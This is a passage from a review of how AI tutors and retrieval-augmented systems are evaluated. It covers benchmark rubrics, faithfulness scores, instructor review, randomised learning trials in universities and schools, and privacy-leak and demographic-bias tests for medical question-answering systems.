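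The expert tutors' lower scores for identifying mistakes are harder to interpret. Some experts did miss errors, but others may have held back on purpose. A tutor who replies only "24 × 10 = ?" gives the student a clear next step without naming the mistake or explaining anything. Teachers might have valued such a reply more than the four annotators did, who had postgraduate degrees in computer science but were not required to have teaching experience. The annotators applied the rubric fairly consistently, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71 on the 40 conversations that two of them labelled, but this does not show that students learn most from the replies that score highest.

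Maurya and colleagues tested automatic grading with Prometheus2, a model trained to evaluate other models' output, and the small Llama-3.1-8B. On most dimensions, the models' labels correlated negatively with the human ones. Both models are now old, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so a current model might do much better.

Maurya and colleagues also leave open how much each dimension should count, and the benchmark covers only a single reply, so it doesn't measure whether the student goes on to correct the mistake. None of the eight dimensions covers agreement with the course materials, which is a further gap when evaluating a retrieval system. A reply could do well on all eight while using notation the lecturer never introduced.

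In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues (2026) list other benchmarks for AI tutors, including MathTutorBench, which tests whether responses fit students' goals, and TutorUp, which simulates tutoring sessions. The two models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's tutors perform. A developer could use the rubric on a current model, but would need new labels for its replies.

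### LEA's 660 questions

LEA is a tutor at Abertay University in Dundee with three modes: a chat that answers questions, a tutor that asks guiding questions, and a quiz. Its developers built it for a master's course in machine learning and then extended it to an undergraduate course in data structures and a master's course in psychology. To test whether its quality held up, they had a language model write two questions for each detailed learning objective, 660 in all. LEA's chat answered them from each course's documents, and Ragas scored the results:

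| Score | Machine learning (322 questions) | Data structures (180) | Psychology (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Context precision | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Context recall | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

In psychology, the course materials supported only about half of the claims in an average answer, although the answers stayed on topic. The share of supported claims was significantly lower in psychology than in either of the two computing courses, and the difference between those two could be due to chance.

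The fall in faithfulness has at least two possible causes. The developers had written and tuned the chat's instructions for machine learning, so they may suit psychology less well. The psychology materials may also have gaps. They were split into 691 passages, compared with 1,266 for machine learning, and the questions came from the learning objectives whether or not any document covered them. If the documents didn't cover an objective, even a correct answer would score low on faithfulness. Rumble and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. An instructor could separate them by marking which objectives the documents cover and calculating faithfulness only for questions about those objectives.

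The two context scores measure only whether LEA's answers are consistent with the passages it retrieved, as Rumble and colleagues recognise. Ragas normally compares the retrieved passages with an independent reference answer, but the researchers had none, so they used LEA's own answers. If a psychology student asks about working memory and LEA answers from a passage on long-term memory, context precision can be perfect even though the search failed.

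Context recall here is almost the same as faithfulness, because both measure how much of LEA's answer the passages support. Yet for data structures, recall is 0.40 and faithfulness is 0.61. The gap may arise partly because the software checks whole sentences for recall but single claims for faithfulness, so one unsupported detail can make an otherwise supported sentence fail. Rumble and colleagues suggest that recall was low because their method of splitting documents broke up code examples. That is plausible, but the score can't show that the search missed any code, because there was no independent answer to establish which code it should have found.

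The questions may also have been too easy to search for, because a model that writes a question from a learning objective will tend to use the vocabulary of the course. Real students may not use that vocabulary. One calculus student in the study by Barghorn and colleagues asked, "Where did the 1/2 come from?" *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) warns that a retrieval system can do well on its own metric without improving learning if its search does not suit the way students ask questions.

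Ragas scored only the chat, so it could not reveal faults elsewhere. When the developers added the new courses, LEA's quiz mode wrote questions about Python code for psychology students, whose course has no programming, and used Python instead of C++ in the data structures course. The developers fixed this by specifying which programming language, if any, each course uses.

### Simulated learners and eight students

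Before any class used LEA, its developers tested it with simulated learners. These learners had six profiles, which differed in prior knowledge, motivation and learning rate, and they produced 14,143 interactions on the machine-learning course. A language-model judge scored the tutor mode 0.81 for adapting its feedback appropriately, above the target of 0.80.

The developers then offered LEA to the 41 students on the course and surveyed them near the end of term. Of the eight who replied, seven agreed that the tutor's questions helped them think more deeply, but only three agreed that it adapted appropriately when they said they were unsure. One student got through the dialogue by copying LEA's own text back as a reply. Two found its encouragement disconnected from the conversation.

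Part of the problem with the simulation was circular. LEA estimates how hard a student is working mentally with this formula:

Cognitive load = 0.5 + G + 4.5 × (1 − A) + 0.1 × Q + T

G is the difficulty of the next objective, A is the student's average accuracy over the last four responses, Q is the number of interactions so far, and T is 1 for an open-ended task and 0 otherwise. If a student guesses four answers in a row correctly, A is 1 and the largest term drops to zero, even if the student is confused. Similar formulas produced the simulated learners' mental states, so a simulation was unlikely to expose this kind of error.

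The average also hid differences between learner profiles. In the simulation, LEA had already scored significantly lower for two profiles with little prior knowledge on a separate measure of how well it matched its help to the learner's state.

Eight replies are weak evidence about the class. Even if the eight students were a random sample, the share of all students who would agree that LEA adapted well could plausibly be between 9% and 76%. But they were volunteers, and five had used LEA only once or twice. The 3 out of 8 also can't be compared directly with 0.81, because it is a count of satisfied students and 0.81 is an average grade for responses. The replies are more useful for revealing specific faults, such as a bug that made the quiz repeat questions, which two students reported and the simulation had not covered.

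The students were sometimes more positive than the simulation. All eight said the quiz questions matched the course, although the judge's score for this, 0.75, missed its target. All eight also said LEA helped them understand the course better, but the researchers did not test their understanding. Three students agreed in one part of the survey that they trusted LEA's information and in another that they did not. They may have agreed without reading the statements closely.

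### What an instructor keeps and deletes

Instructors can judge whether an answer suits the course and the person asking, which neither Ragas nor a student survey measures well. Barghorn and colleagues studied this in a first-year calculus course at EPFL, a university in Lausanne. They trained a small language model on past questions and the instructor's answers. The course website attaches every question to an exercise or a paragraph of the lecture notes, so the model received that text directly, without a search. The results therefore concern how well the model answered when given relevant material.

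Five calculus instructors, averaging nearly ten years' experience, assessed the model's answers to 150 past questions. They saw each answer beside the original instructor's.

| Judgement | Share of the 150 answers |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 75.3% |
| Complete | 64.0% |
| Fully matched what the student wanted | 44.7% |
| As good as the instructor's answer, or better | 36.0% |
| Clear and focused | 33.3% |

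Some correct answers were still unsuitable. The model did well when students wanted an explanation, but it often gave a long one when they wanted a hint or a quick check of their result. Instructors who rated the same answers agreed on correctness for 92% of them but on relevance for only 62%, partly because some found extra detail helpful and others found it distracting. An automatic judge, o4-mini, agreed with the instructors on 55% of ratings, averaged across correctness, relevance and completeness.

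The team then used the model on the course forum in autumn 2025. It replied to questions almost at once, and the instructor reviewed each reply within about 24 hours. By late November, students had asked 569 questions. The instructor approved 26.3% of the replies unchanged, edited 1.4%, added a comment to 27.6% and deleted 44.7%.

The deletion rate is much higher than the benchmark's error rate. According to the instructor, most of the deleted replies contained no factual error. More often they were too complex or answered a question the student had not meant to ask. The forum questions may also have been harder for the model than the selected test questions, and some arrived as photographs of handwritten notes. The team changed the system during the semester to address such problems, so the figures cover several versions of it.

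Students were more favourable. Of 105 who had used the forum and answered a survey, 72% agreed the replies were helpful, and 39% trusted them enough to use them without always checking. Students who had found the replies useless may have been less likely to answer the survey. A student may also read a reply in the evening and finish the exercise before the instructor deletes the reply the next day.

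In an earlier round of expert review, the instructor took about three and a half hours to assess 40 answers from one model, or roughly five minutes each. On the forum, reviewing replies is already part of the teaching, so the evaluation adds little work, but it depends on one person, who had also helped develop the system. If a second instructor reviewed a sample of the replies without seeing the first instructor's decisions, this would show how many deletions reflect faults that other teachers would also see and how many reflect one instructor's way of teaching.

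## Trials that measure what students learn

An instructor may approve every reply a course assistant writes and still not know whether students learn more with it. To find out, researchers can give the assistant to a random half of the students and later test everyone without it. Several such trials appeared in 2026, and their results range from lower grades to higher ones.

### What a learning trial has to fix

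A university testing a retrieval tutor in its thermodynamics course can randomly assign whole classes to use the tutor or go without it. This makes students less likely to pass the tutor's explanations on to friends in the other group. But teachers differ in how well they teach and how strictly they mark. With only a few classes in each group, chance can put most of the strict markers in one group, however many students take part.

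The university also has to decide what to offer students who don't get the AI tutor. They might revise alone, see a human tutor or use any chatbot they like. Most students now have access to a chatbot, so a trial usually measures what the AI tutor adds beyond that access.

All students have to take the final test without the tutor, because those who do well with its help may not do as well without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

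Some students who have access to a tutor will never open it. The safest analysis compares everyone who had access with everyone who did not, because random assignment made those two groups alike. If access makes no difference to students who never open the tutor, researchers can also estimate its effect on those who do:

Effect on users = effect of access ÷ share of students who used the tutor

For example, if access raises the class average by 2 marks and 40% of students use the tutor, the effect on users is 5 marks.

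After dropout, randomly assigned groups may no longer be comparable. If weaker students skip the final test only in the group without the tutor, that group's average will rise and the tutor will look less useful than it is.

Because trials use different exams, researchers usually express their results in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.

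Effect size = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose scores on a thermodynamics exam have a standard deviation of 10 marks. A tutor that raises the average by 3 marks has an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile. On an exam with a standard deviation of 5, the same 3 marks would be an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, so effect sizes from different tests are only roughly comparable.

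### Two university tutors that retrieved course material

Liu, Sweet and colleagues tested a retrieval tutor at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and searched course materials that each instructor selected. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers randomised the instructors within groups teaching the same or similar courses. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 instructors added the tutor and 15 taught without it.

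*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports that access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence. The abstract gives only the larger figure. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignment submissions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

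Few students used the tutor, which makes these losses hard to explain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the researchers' figures that about 15% of students with access used it at least once and about 40% of those had only one session. If access affected grades only through use, the loss among users would be about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 ÷ 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Even if use was twice as high in the courses behind the 0.37 estimate, the loss would be more than 1.2 standard deviations. According to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the findings also held for students who had access but did not use the tutor.

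The tutor's answers therefore probably did not cause most of the loss. Instructors who had the tutor may have taught differently or given less help. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching and marking could also explain part of the loss. Final grades also measure learning imperfectly. If quizzes and submissions counted towards them, lower participation would have reduced grades even among students who knew just as much. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had produced no clear findings, and the university has delayed a wider release.

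*AI Tutors in Higher Education* reports a semester-long field experiment on another retrieval tutor, with about 450 undergraduates who studied either in person or online. The researchers tested and surveyed students before and after, and found no statistically significant effect on achievement, interest, confidence or engagement. *AI chatbots in higher education* (April 2026) appears to be the published journal version.

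This result doesn't rule out a useful benefit. If the researchers assigned students individually, half to each group, and made no adjustment for earlier scores, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.26 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a smaller one. If they randomly assigned whole classes instead, the trial would have been less sensitive.

### Tools that instructors designed

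In the largest of the trials, Li, Bray and colleagues asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and found that the tools improved learning (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026). The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 55 classes with 7,200 students, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, forecasting and data analysis. Before each term, the team grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would introduce their tools at once and which would wait a term.

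The researchers compared each class's exam results with its results in earlier years. If the average rises by 4 marks in a class with the tools and by 2 marks in a class without them, the estimated effect is 2 marks, because the other 2 probably came from something that affected both classes. This comparison removes stable differences between instructors, which helps considerably when exams vary from class to class.

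Students took all the analysed exams in person under supervision, most of them on paper. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) in the analysis of individual students' results. The gain was 0.26 (0.02 to 0.51) in the analysis of class averages, which included students who had not consented to share their own data. Li and colleagues found no detectable change in engagement or course evaluations, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown the gain.

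The trial can't show what retrieval contributed. The instructors built 33 types of tool, including practice tutors, simulated clients and mock job interviews. The researchers catalogued the tools in 30 classes. Students in 25 of those classes had some form of course guide, and some of these guides explained concepts from the course's own material. But the researchers classified the tools by teaching purpose, not by whether they searched for passages, and the trial was too small to compare the types.

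The exclusions also leave some doubt. Only 44 of the 67 class-terms (one class taught for one term) entered the main analysis of learning. The researchers dropped ten because students could have used AI in the exam, which would inflate the scores. This rule is sensible, but they added it after registering their plan. The plausible ranges start close to zero, so a different set of classes might not have produced a statistically significant result.

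Many of the instructors were also co-authors. They chose their measure of learning before they knew which group they were in, but they knew their group while teaching, and some may have prepared students in the treatment group more carefully for the exam.

### Two trials in schools

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, in English secondary schools. GCSEs are national exams that pupils usually take at 16. Medly links several language models to a knowledge base for the exam curriculum. This suggests retrieval, but it is unclear from the description how the models use the knowledge base.

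In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 929 students to revise with Medly or with any other resources, for about 30 minutes a week over four weeks. Those who took the final test averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 with Medly and 11.39 without it, after adjustment for earlier scores. The difference of 2.56 marks equals 0.33 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.48. Software marked the tests, and teachers checked the marks and could change them. The teachers probably knew which students had used Medly.

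Nearly a third of the students (30.7%) never took the final test. Dropout was 27.7% in the Medly group and 33.2% in the other group, so about 7.6% of the Medly students who finished might have dropped out if they had been in the other group. Leaving these students out would cut the effect from 0.33 to about 0.18 if they were all top scorers, or raise it to about 0.48 if they were all bottom scorers. This assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that Medly never caused anyone to drop out. The true effect could be lower than 0.18 if different kinds of students left each group.

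Oreopoulos and Low studied Khan Academy's maths exercises together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use the exercises and the tutor during daily remedial lessons. Khanmigo gives hints on the exercise a student is working on, and the researchers do not mention it searching course documents.

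Over a year, the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more in maths than the other grades. The estimated gain was 0.14 for students who took part actively all year. These modest gains may come from the exercises, because earlier studies found similar gains from Khan Academy without AI. The median student sent Khanmigo no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and asked for help in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

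More involvement by teachers may increase use. In an Arizona school district where 6,000 students used an AI maths tutor called Goblins, teachers could choose the problems. Barshay reports that half the students solved at least two problems a week. They scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less, but students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so greater motivation may explain the difference.

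Greater use doesn't guarantee more learning, however. In *Access is Not Enough*, Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) ran two randomised trials in elementary schools of an AI reading platform that students used either alone or with an in-person tutor. The tutors increased engagement but, according to Oreopoulos and Low, not achievement.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Did the system retrieve course material? | Assessment | Effect (standard deviations) |
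|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Final course grades | −0.37 in sections of the same course |
| *AI Tutors in Higher Education* | Yes | Tests before and after | Not statistically significant |
| Li and colleagues | Some tools drew on it | Supervised exams | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Probably, from an exam-curriculum knowledge base | 35-mark test on one topic | +0.33 |
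| Oreopoulos and Low | No retrieval described | District maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |

The two systems that clearly used retrieval did worst, but this is weak evidence against retrieval because the trials also differed in almost everything else, including subject, students' ages and amount of use.

Li and colleagues attribute their better result to letting instructors design the tools. That is plausible, but Maryland's instructors also had some control. They chose the materials and could switch the tutor from giving direct answers to guiding students towards them. Only two had the guiding mode on at the end of the term, whereas most instructors in the 19-university trial required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. The gain could have come from this requirement, the instructors' involvement or the extra practice that many of the tools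 offered.

Experiments that randomise the tutor's design are better evidence. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, a textbook with unrestricted access to an AI tutor, or a textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading on their own. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and unrestricted access worked better than restricted access. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a maths experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found the most encouraging delayed results when the AI was built into the steps students followed to master an exercise, though the gains were marginally significant. Design seems to matter, but these results don't support a general rule that a tutor should withhold help.

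Another explanation is that students use AI in place of their own effort. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. They gave a randomly chosen group an ordinary ChatGPT account, without course retrieval, to use for the task. On tests without AI, this group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

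The gains lasted among students who had used AI mainly to explain concepts. Students who had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but not a week later, when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who delegated the writing may have been less interested from the start. They also made up only 9% of AI users.

In Maryland, about 74% of requests to the tutor sought information, explanations or solutions, while only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. Students could have been avoiding effort, but asking for an explanation can also be a good way to study. Avoiding effort by using the tutor also can't explain losses among the large majority who never opened it. Contractor and Reyes provided GPT-4o, the same model the Maryland tutor used, so a weak model is unlikely to be the whole reason for the Maryland result.

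Differences between the assessments may explain much of the remaining variation. Students took the GCSE test straight after four weeks of revision on the single topic it covered, while the Tennessee test covered a year of mathematics. Practice on a narrow topic usually has a larger effect on a test of that topic than on a broader test. No trial gave both kinds of test to the same students, so the data can't separate the effect of the tutor's quality from that of the choice of test. The Maryland researchers could learn more by analysing supervised exam scores separately from the rest of the grade.

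The trials also differed in their participants. The Tennessee lessons were for students below grade level, who may find it harder to ask a tutor a useful question. The 19-university trial recruited instructors who were willing to design an AI tool, and other instructors might have less success. In Maryland, the estimated loss was more than twice as large for first-generation students as for other students. This suggests the mix of students can change a trial's average result, although evidence for differences between groups was generally limited.

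### Whether technical scores predict learning

None of these trials appears to have reported a retrieval or faithfulness score for its tutor, so there is no direct evidence on whether students learn more from a tutor with a faithfulness score of 0.9 than from one with a score of 0.6.

*Leveraging RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Engineering Education* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports both the quality of a retrieval tutor's answers and the course results of students who used it. The researchers offered the tutor to volunteers in two electrical engineering courses and rated 260 of its 27,242 exchanges with students by hand. About 94% were rated factually accurate and 98% relevant. In circuit analysis, students who used the tutor for at least nine homework assignments finished 3.3 percentage points (0.32 standard deviations) above non-users. In signal processing, students who used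 it for only one or two assignments finished 0.30 standard deviations below non-users.

Xie and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of the answers each student received with that student's grade, so the ratings can't show that accurate answers helped. They acknowledge that the frequent users may also have been better students already.

Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial in 11 Ghanaian schools in which two weekly sessions with Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, raised learning by about 0.36 standard deviations. The evidence on answer quality for Rori comes from Levonian and colleagues, who had educators rank textbook-based answers to questions from another platform, so the rankings don't describe what the Ghanaian students saw.

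Technical scores could fail to predict trial results even if good answers help the students who read them. If better search raised users' exam scores by 0.2 standard deviations but only 15% of the class used the tutor, the class average would rise by 0.03 standard deviations, which none of these trials could detect. Researchers may also keep the worst systems out of their trials. In the 19-university trial, one instructor withheld the planned tools because their answers were not accurate enough. If every tutor that reaches students is fairly accurate, the remaining differences in accuracy may have little effect on learning, even though a very inaccurate tutor would do harm.

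A direct test would randomly assign students in the same course to two versions of a tutor that differ only in their search. Researchers would score both versions on the questions students asked, then compare results on an exam without AI. The number of students needed depends on the expected difference in learning, d, in standard deviations:

Students per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a trial would need about 1,600 students in each group. If only half of the students offered the tutor used it, the average difference would shrink to 0.05, and each group would need about 6,400.

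A comparison by topic would need fewer students. In the thermodynamics course, researchers could remove the lecture on fugacity from the tutor's corpus for a random half of the class and the lecture on vapour pressure for the other half. Everyone would still have both lectures on the course website. If retrieval helps, each half should do better on exam questions about the topic its tutor could search, and differences in general ability between the two halves would largely cancel out.

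## Ethical questions that evaluations leave out

Average scores don't show whether a system protects privacy or serves everyone equally well, and few researchers test for these separately. A tutoring system can raise a class's average exam score and still show one student's records to another, or be useless to the only blind student in the class. A clinical system can answer most questions correctly while exposing patients' notes or giving some groups worse advice.

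### What healthcare studies report

Amugongo and colleagues reviewed 70 healthcare studies, of which 69 assessed accuracy. They name only two that addressed privacy. One removed identifying details about patients or doctors from its documents, and the other put several layers of security around a commercial model. Both are sensible precautions, but neither measures whether the finished system reveals anything about a patient.

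The review also reports that three of 37 studies tested for harm, although it covers 70 studies. The 37 probably comes from an earlier version, because the review's limitations section also gives a search period that ends 11 months before the one in its methods. The share of all 70 studies that tested safety is therefore unknown, but most did not assess bias.

Zhao and colleagues found a formal safety measure in 45 of their 157 studies, but those 45 defined safety differently. In 22 of them, the main measure was a safety or harm score within a broader rubric. Another 10 measured clinical errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take. Six treated false or unsupported statements as the safety problem, five tested protections against harmful content or misuse, and two dealt with public-health misinformation. A system could therefore pass a test of whether it blocks harmful requests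 and still recommend the standard dose of enoxaparin to a patient whose kidneys have failed.

Of the 157 studies, 49 used real patient data. Of these, 33 reported removing patients' identities, and 23 reported approval, an exemption or a waiver from an ethics board. Some of the others may have taken these steps without reporting them.

Only 12 of the 67 studies in the earlier review by Miao and colleagues addressed any ethical question. Nine dealt with privacy, two with fairness and one with safety. The safety study, of a chatbot for ear, nose and throat medicine, is also one of the three that Amugongo and colleagues count, so the two reviews partly overlap. Miao and colleagues also checked the studies against a reporting checklist for medical AI and found only 6.6% of the patient characteristics it requires, and without those details nobody can compare results between groups of patients.

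### Privacy of the retrieved documents

A retrieval system can breach privacy if the search returns notes the user has no right to see. It can also do so if the model puts a sensitive detail from a permitted note into an answer that doesn't need it. Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *MedPriv-Bench*, tested the answers. They took published case reports and had a language model insert invented sensitive facts, such as untreated depression or homelessness. Another model then wrote clinical questions that were easier to answer well by using those facts. This produced 2,938 cases, of which the researchers used 738 to test models:

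Leak rate = answers that reveal at least one inserted fact ÷ all answers

| Model | Usefulness (0–5) | Leak rate | Usefulness with a privacy instruction | Leak rate with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 4.89 | 70.2% | 4.88 | 54.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.71 | 89.0% | 4.60 | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 4.54 | 85.5% | 4.48 | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.14 | 98.4% | 4.32 | 93.2% |

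GPT-5-nano gave the most useful answers but still revealed a sensitive fact in most of them. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced leaks considerably in some of them but had no effect on Qwen. Limiting answers to 100 words worked better. Combining this limit with the privacy instruction reduced GPT-5-nano's leak rate to 14.8%, but its usefulness score fell to 4.53.

The exact rates are uncertain because a small language model did the counting. In a check of 350 answers from seven models, it found leaks in 63.7%, while human reviewers found them in 47.3%. It overcounted for six of the models but undercounted for GPT-5-nano, whose answers were the longest. The small model gave GPT-5-nano the lowest leak rate, but human reviewers found fewer leaks in the answers from Llama and Claude than in those from GPT-5-nano.

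Whether a disclosure is a breach also depends on who reads it. A nurse planning a patient's discharge may need to know that the patient lives in his car, because his injections have to stay refrigerated. MedPriv-Bench counts this disclosure as a leak regardless of who reads it. The researchers also gave the models the right passages, so the benchmark can't measure how often a search would return another patient's notes.

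Other tests check whether the documents themselves can be extracted. *Privacy-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses 250 prompts per corpus and counts the responses that copy stored text or closely resemble it. Two of its corpora contain conversations between patients and doctors. A count of copied text can exaggerate the harm because much of a medical record is standard wording. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) measured how much of the copied text was standard wording for a model trained on family doctors' notes. When the attacker knew a patient's name, date of birth, last visit, doctor and clinic, the model reproduced text from its training notes in 95.9% of outputs. But 36% of the text that matched the patient's notes came from templates. An attacker who knew only public demographic facts could identify sensitive diagnoses no better than chance.

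That model had learned the notes in training, so its leak rate doesn't apply to a retrieval system, but the same test design would work for one. A hospital could add invented patients to a test copy of its records, then have testers play a stranger, a relative and a billing clerk, each with different knowledge and access rights. It would count the searches that returned a forbidden passage separately from the answers that revealed forbidden information. Neither count would show what happens to data sent to an outside company, which matters because 53 of the 70 studies in the review by Amugongo and colleagues used proprietary models.

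### Differences between groups of patients

An evaluator can test whether a system treats groups differently by changing only the patient's race or gender in a question and comparing the results. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025) did this in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, using a system that retrieved 15 passages per question. For a small DeepSeek model on the MedMCQA exam questions, 68% of the distinct passages retrieved were shared between versions. For a pair of versions, this would mean about 12 of the 15 passages were the same.

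The researchers then compared accuracy:

Accuracy gap = accuracy for the best-served group − accuracy for the worst-served group

The accuracy gap between groups fell from 13 percentage points to 7 when the system answered several versions of each question and chose the most common answer. These results are weak evidence because the model was right only 18.7% of the time before this change and 22.9% after it, while random guessing would average 25%. It is also unclear why any gap remained, since a shared answer should be equally right for every group.

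Chance can also create a gap between patient groups, especially when an evaluator compares the best and worst of several groups. Running the same question several times shows how much the answers vary when nothing about the patient has changed. Clinicians also have to remove questions whose correct answer differs between groups. For example, a common formula for kidney function gives a lower result for a woman than for a man with the same age, weight and blood test result, so the right enoxaparin dose may differ.

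Larger tests have used models without retrieval. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* presented 286 cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in eight combinations of race and sex. Across 123,552 responses, basic prompts produced ten significant differences in accuracy between groups, while prompts for step-by-step reasoning produced none.

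A model can be equally accurate for different groups of patients and still treat them differently. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 social and demographic versions. The models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, although the clinical facts were identical. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model can give the right answer but add a stereotyped assumption, such as that the patient won't take the medicine. Evaluators therefore need to read the explanations as well as compare the answers.

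Removing race and sex from the record may not prevent bias. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) cites evidence that other details in clinical notes can trigger the same bias in emergency triage.

### Whether retrieval reduces or increases bias

Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, measured how strongly Llama-3-8B favoured stereotypes, with and without retrieved text. Higher scores mean more bias:

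| Prompt | No retrieval | Retrieval from Wikipedia | Retrieval from web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

Retrieval reduced bias when the model answered directly and increased it when the model reasoned first. Reasoning alone made almost no difference, so the increase came from the combination. Retrieval also increased bias about social class even when the model answered directly. The main results come from single runs of a small, older model on general text, so they don't show what a current clinical system would do. They conflict with the radiology result, in which step-by-step prompts removed the differences between groups. Developers therefore can't assume that a prompt that reduced one kind of bias will reduce another.

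In *Who Benefits from RAG?*, Dehghan and McDonald (2026) had two language models write encyclopedia articles from their titles, or titles from articles, after retrieving ten related documents. Retrieval generally improved the output but widened the gaps in quality between groups of topics, such as popular and obscure ones.

Stereotyping and unequal quality are different problems, so retrieval can reduce one and worsen the other. Suppose retrieval raises accuracy from 80% to 90% for questions about a well-studied group of patients, and from 70% to 72% for a neglected group. Both groups get better answers, but the gap grows from 10 points to 18. Whether that is acceptable is partly a moral question. A hospital might reasonably keep the system while it looks for better documents about the neglected group.

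In their study, Dehghan and McDonald grouped articles rather than people, in one case by the first letter of the title. An evaluator can use a formula to calculate the gap between any groups, but the result doesn't show whether the gap is unjust.

### Bias in the choice of sources

Dehghan and McDonald also define three measures that help show where a problem with sources arises. Exposure is how many of the retrieved documents come from a group, utility is how much those documents improve the answers, and attribution is how far the answers rely on them. Suppose dialysis patients get poor answers from a hospital's system. Low exposure would mean the search seldom finds documents about them, while high exposure with low utility would mean it finds documents that don't help.

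In the experiments, all three measures could correlate strongly with a group's accuracy, but sometimes negatively. Adding documents about a neglected group may therefore not improve the answers for that group, so the hospital should rerun the test after each addition. The measures also can't show which documents are missing from the corpus. To find those gaps, specialists and patients' representatives could list the guidance that the corpus should contain and count how much of it is missing.

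Patient records are another source of bias. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* points out that terms such as "drug addict" and "non-compliant" stay in records, where staff copy them into later notes. A system that searches those notes may then pass the label to the model. To test the effect, an evaluator could copy the record of a patient who missed three doses, replace "non-compliant" with "missed three doses" in the copy, and check whether the advice on pain relief changes.

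### Differences between languages

Most of the datasets that Amugongo and colleagues found were in English, and nearly all the rest were in Chinese. *HealMed* (2026) tested models without retrieval on medical questions in nine languages. The best non-proprietary model scored 21.7 percentage points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in English and five other widely used languages.

Retrieval may narrow such gaps if the system searches in the right languages. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2026) compared English, Spanish, French, Italian, Basque and Kazakh. For Basque and Kazakh, searching in both English and the local language worked best and brought accuracy close to that of the other four. For the more widely used languages, English web pages helped most. PubMed lacked adequate coverage of languages other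 than English.

An evaluator can test the search separately from the model, as *MMed-Bench-IR* (2026) does with 2,040 questions in several languages and 80,049 English passages. If the search finds a passage for a question in English but not for the same question in Swahili, the problem is in the search. If it finds the passage for both but the Swahili answer is still worse, the problem is in the model. A hospital should also have local clinicians write some of the questions, because translated ones may miss how patients describe their symptoms. The clinicians would need to check the answers against national guidance, since a faithful summary of an English source may recommend a drug that local pharmacies don't stock.

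### Trust, responsibility and consent

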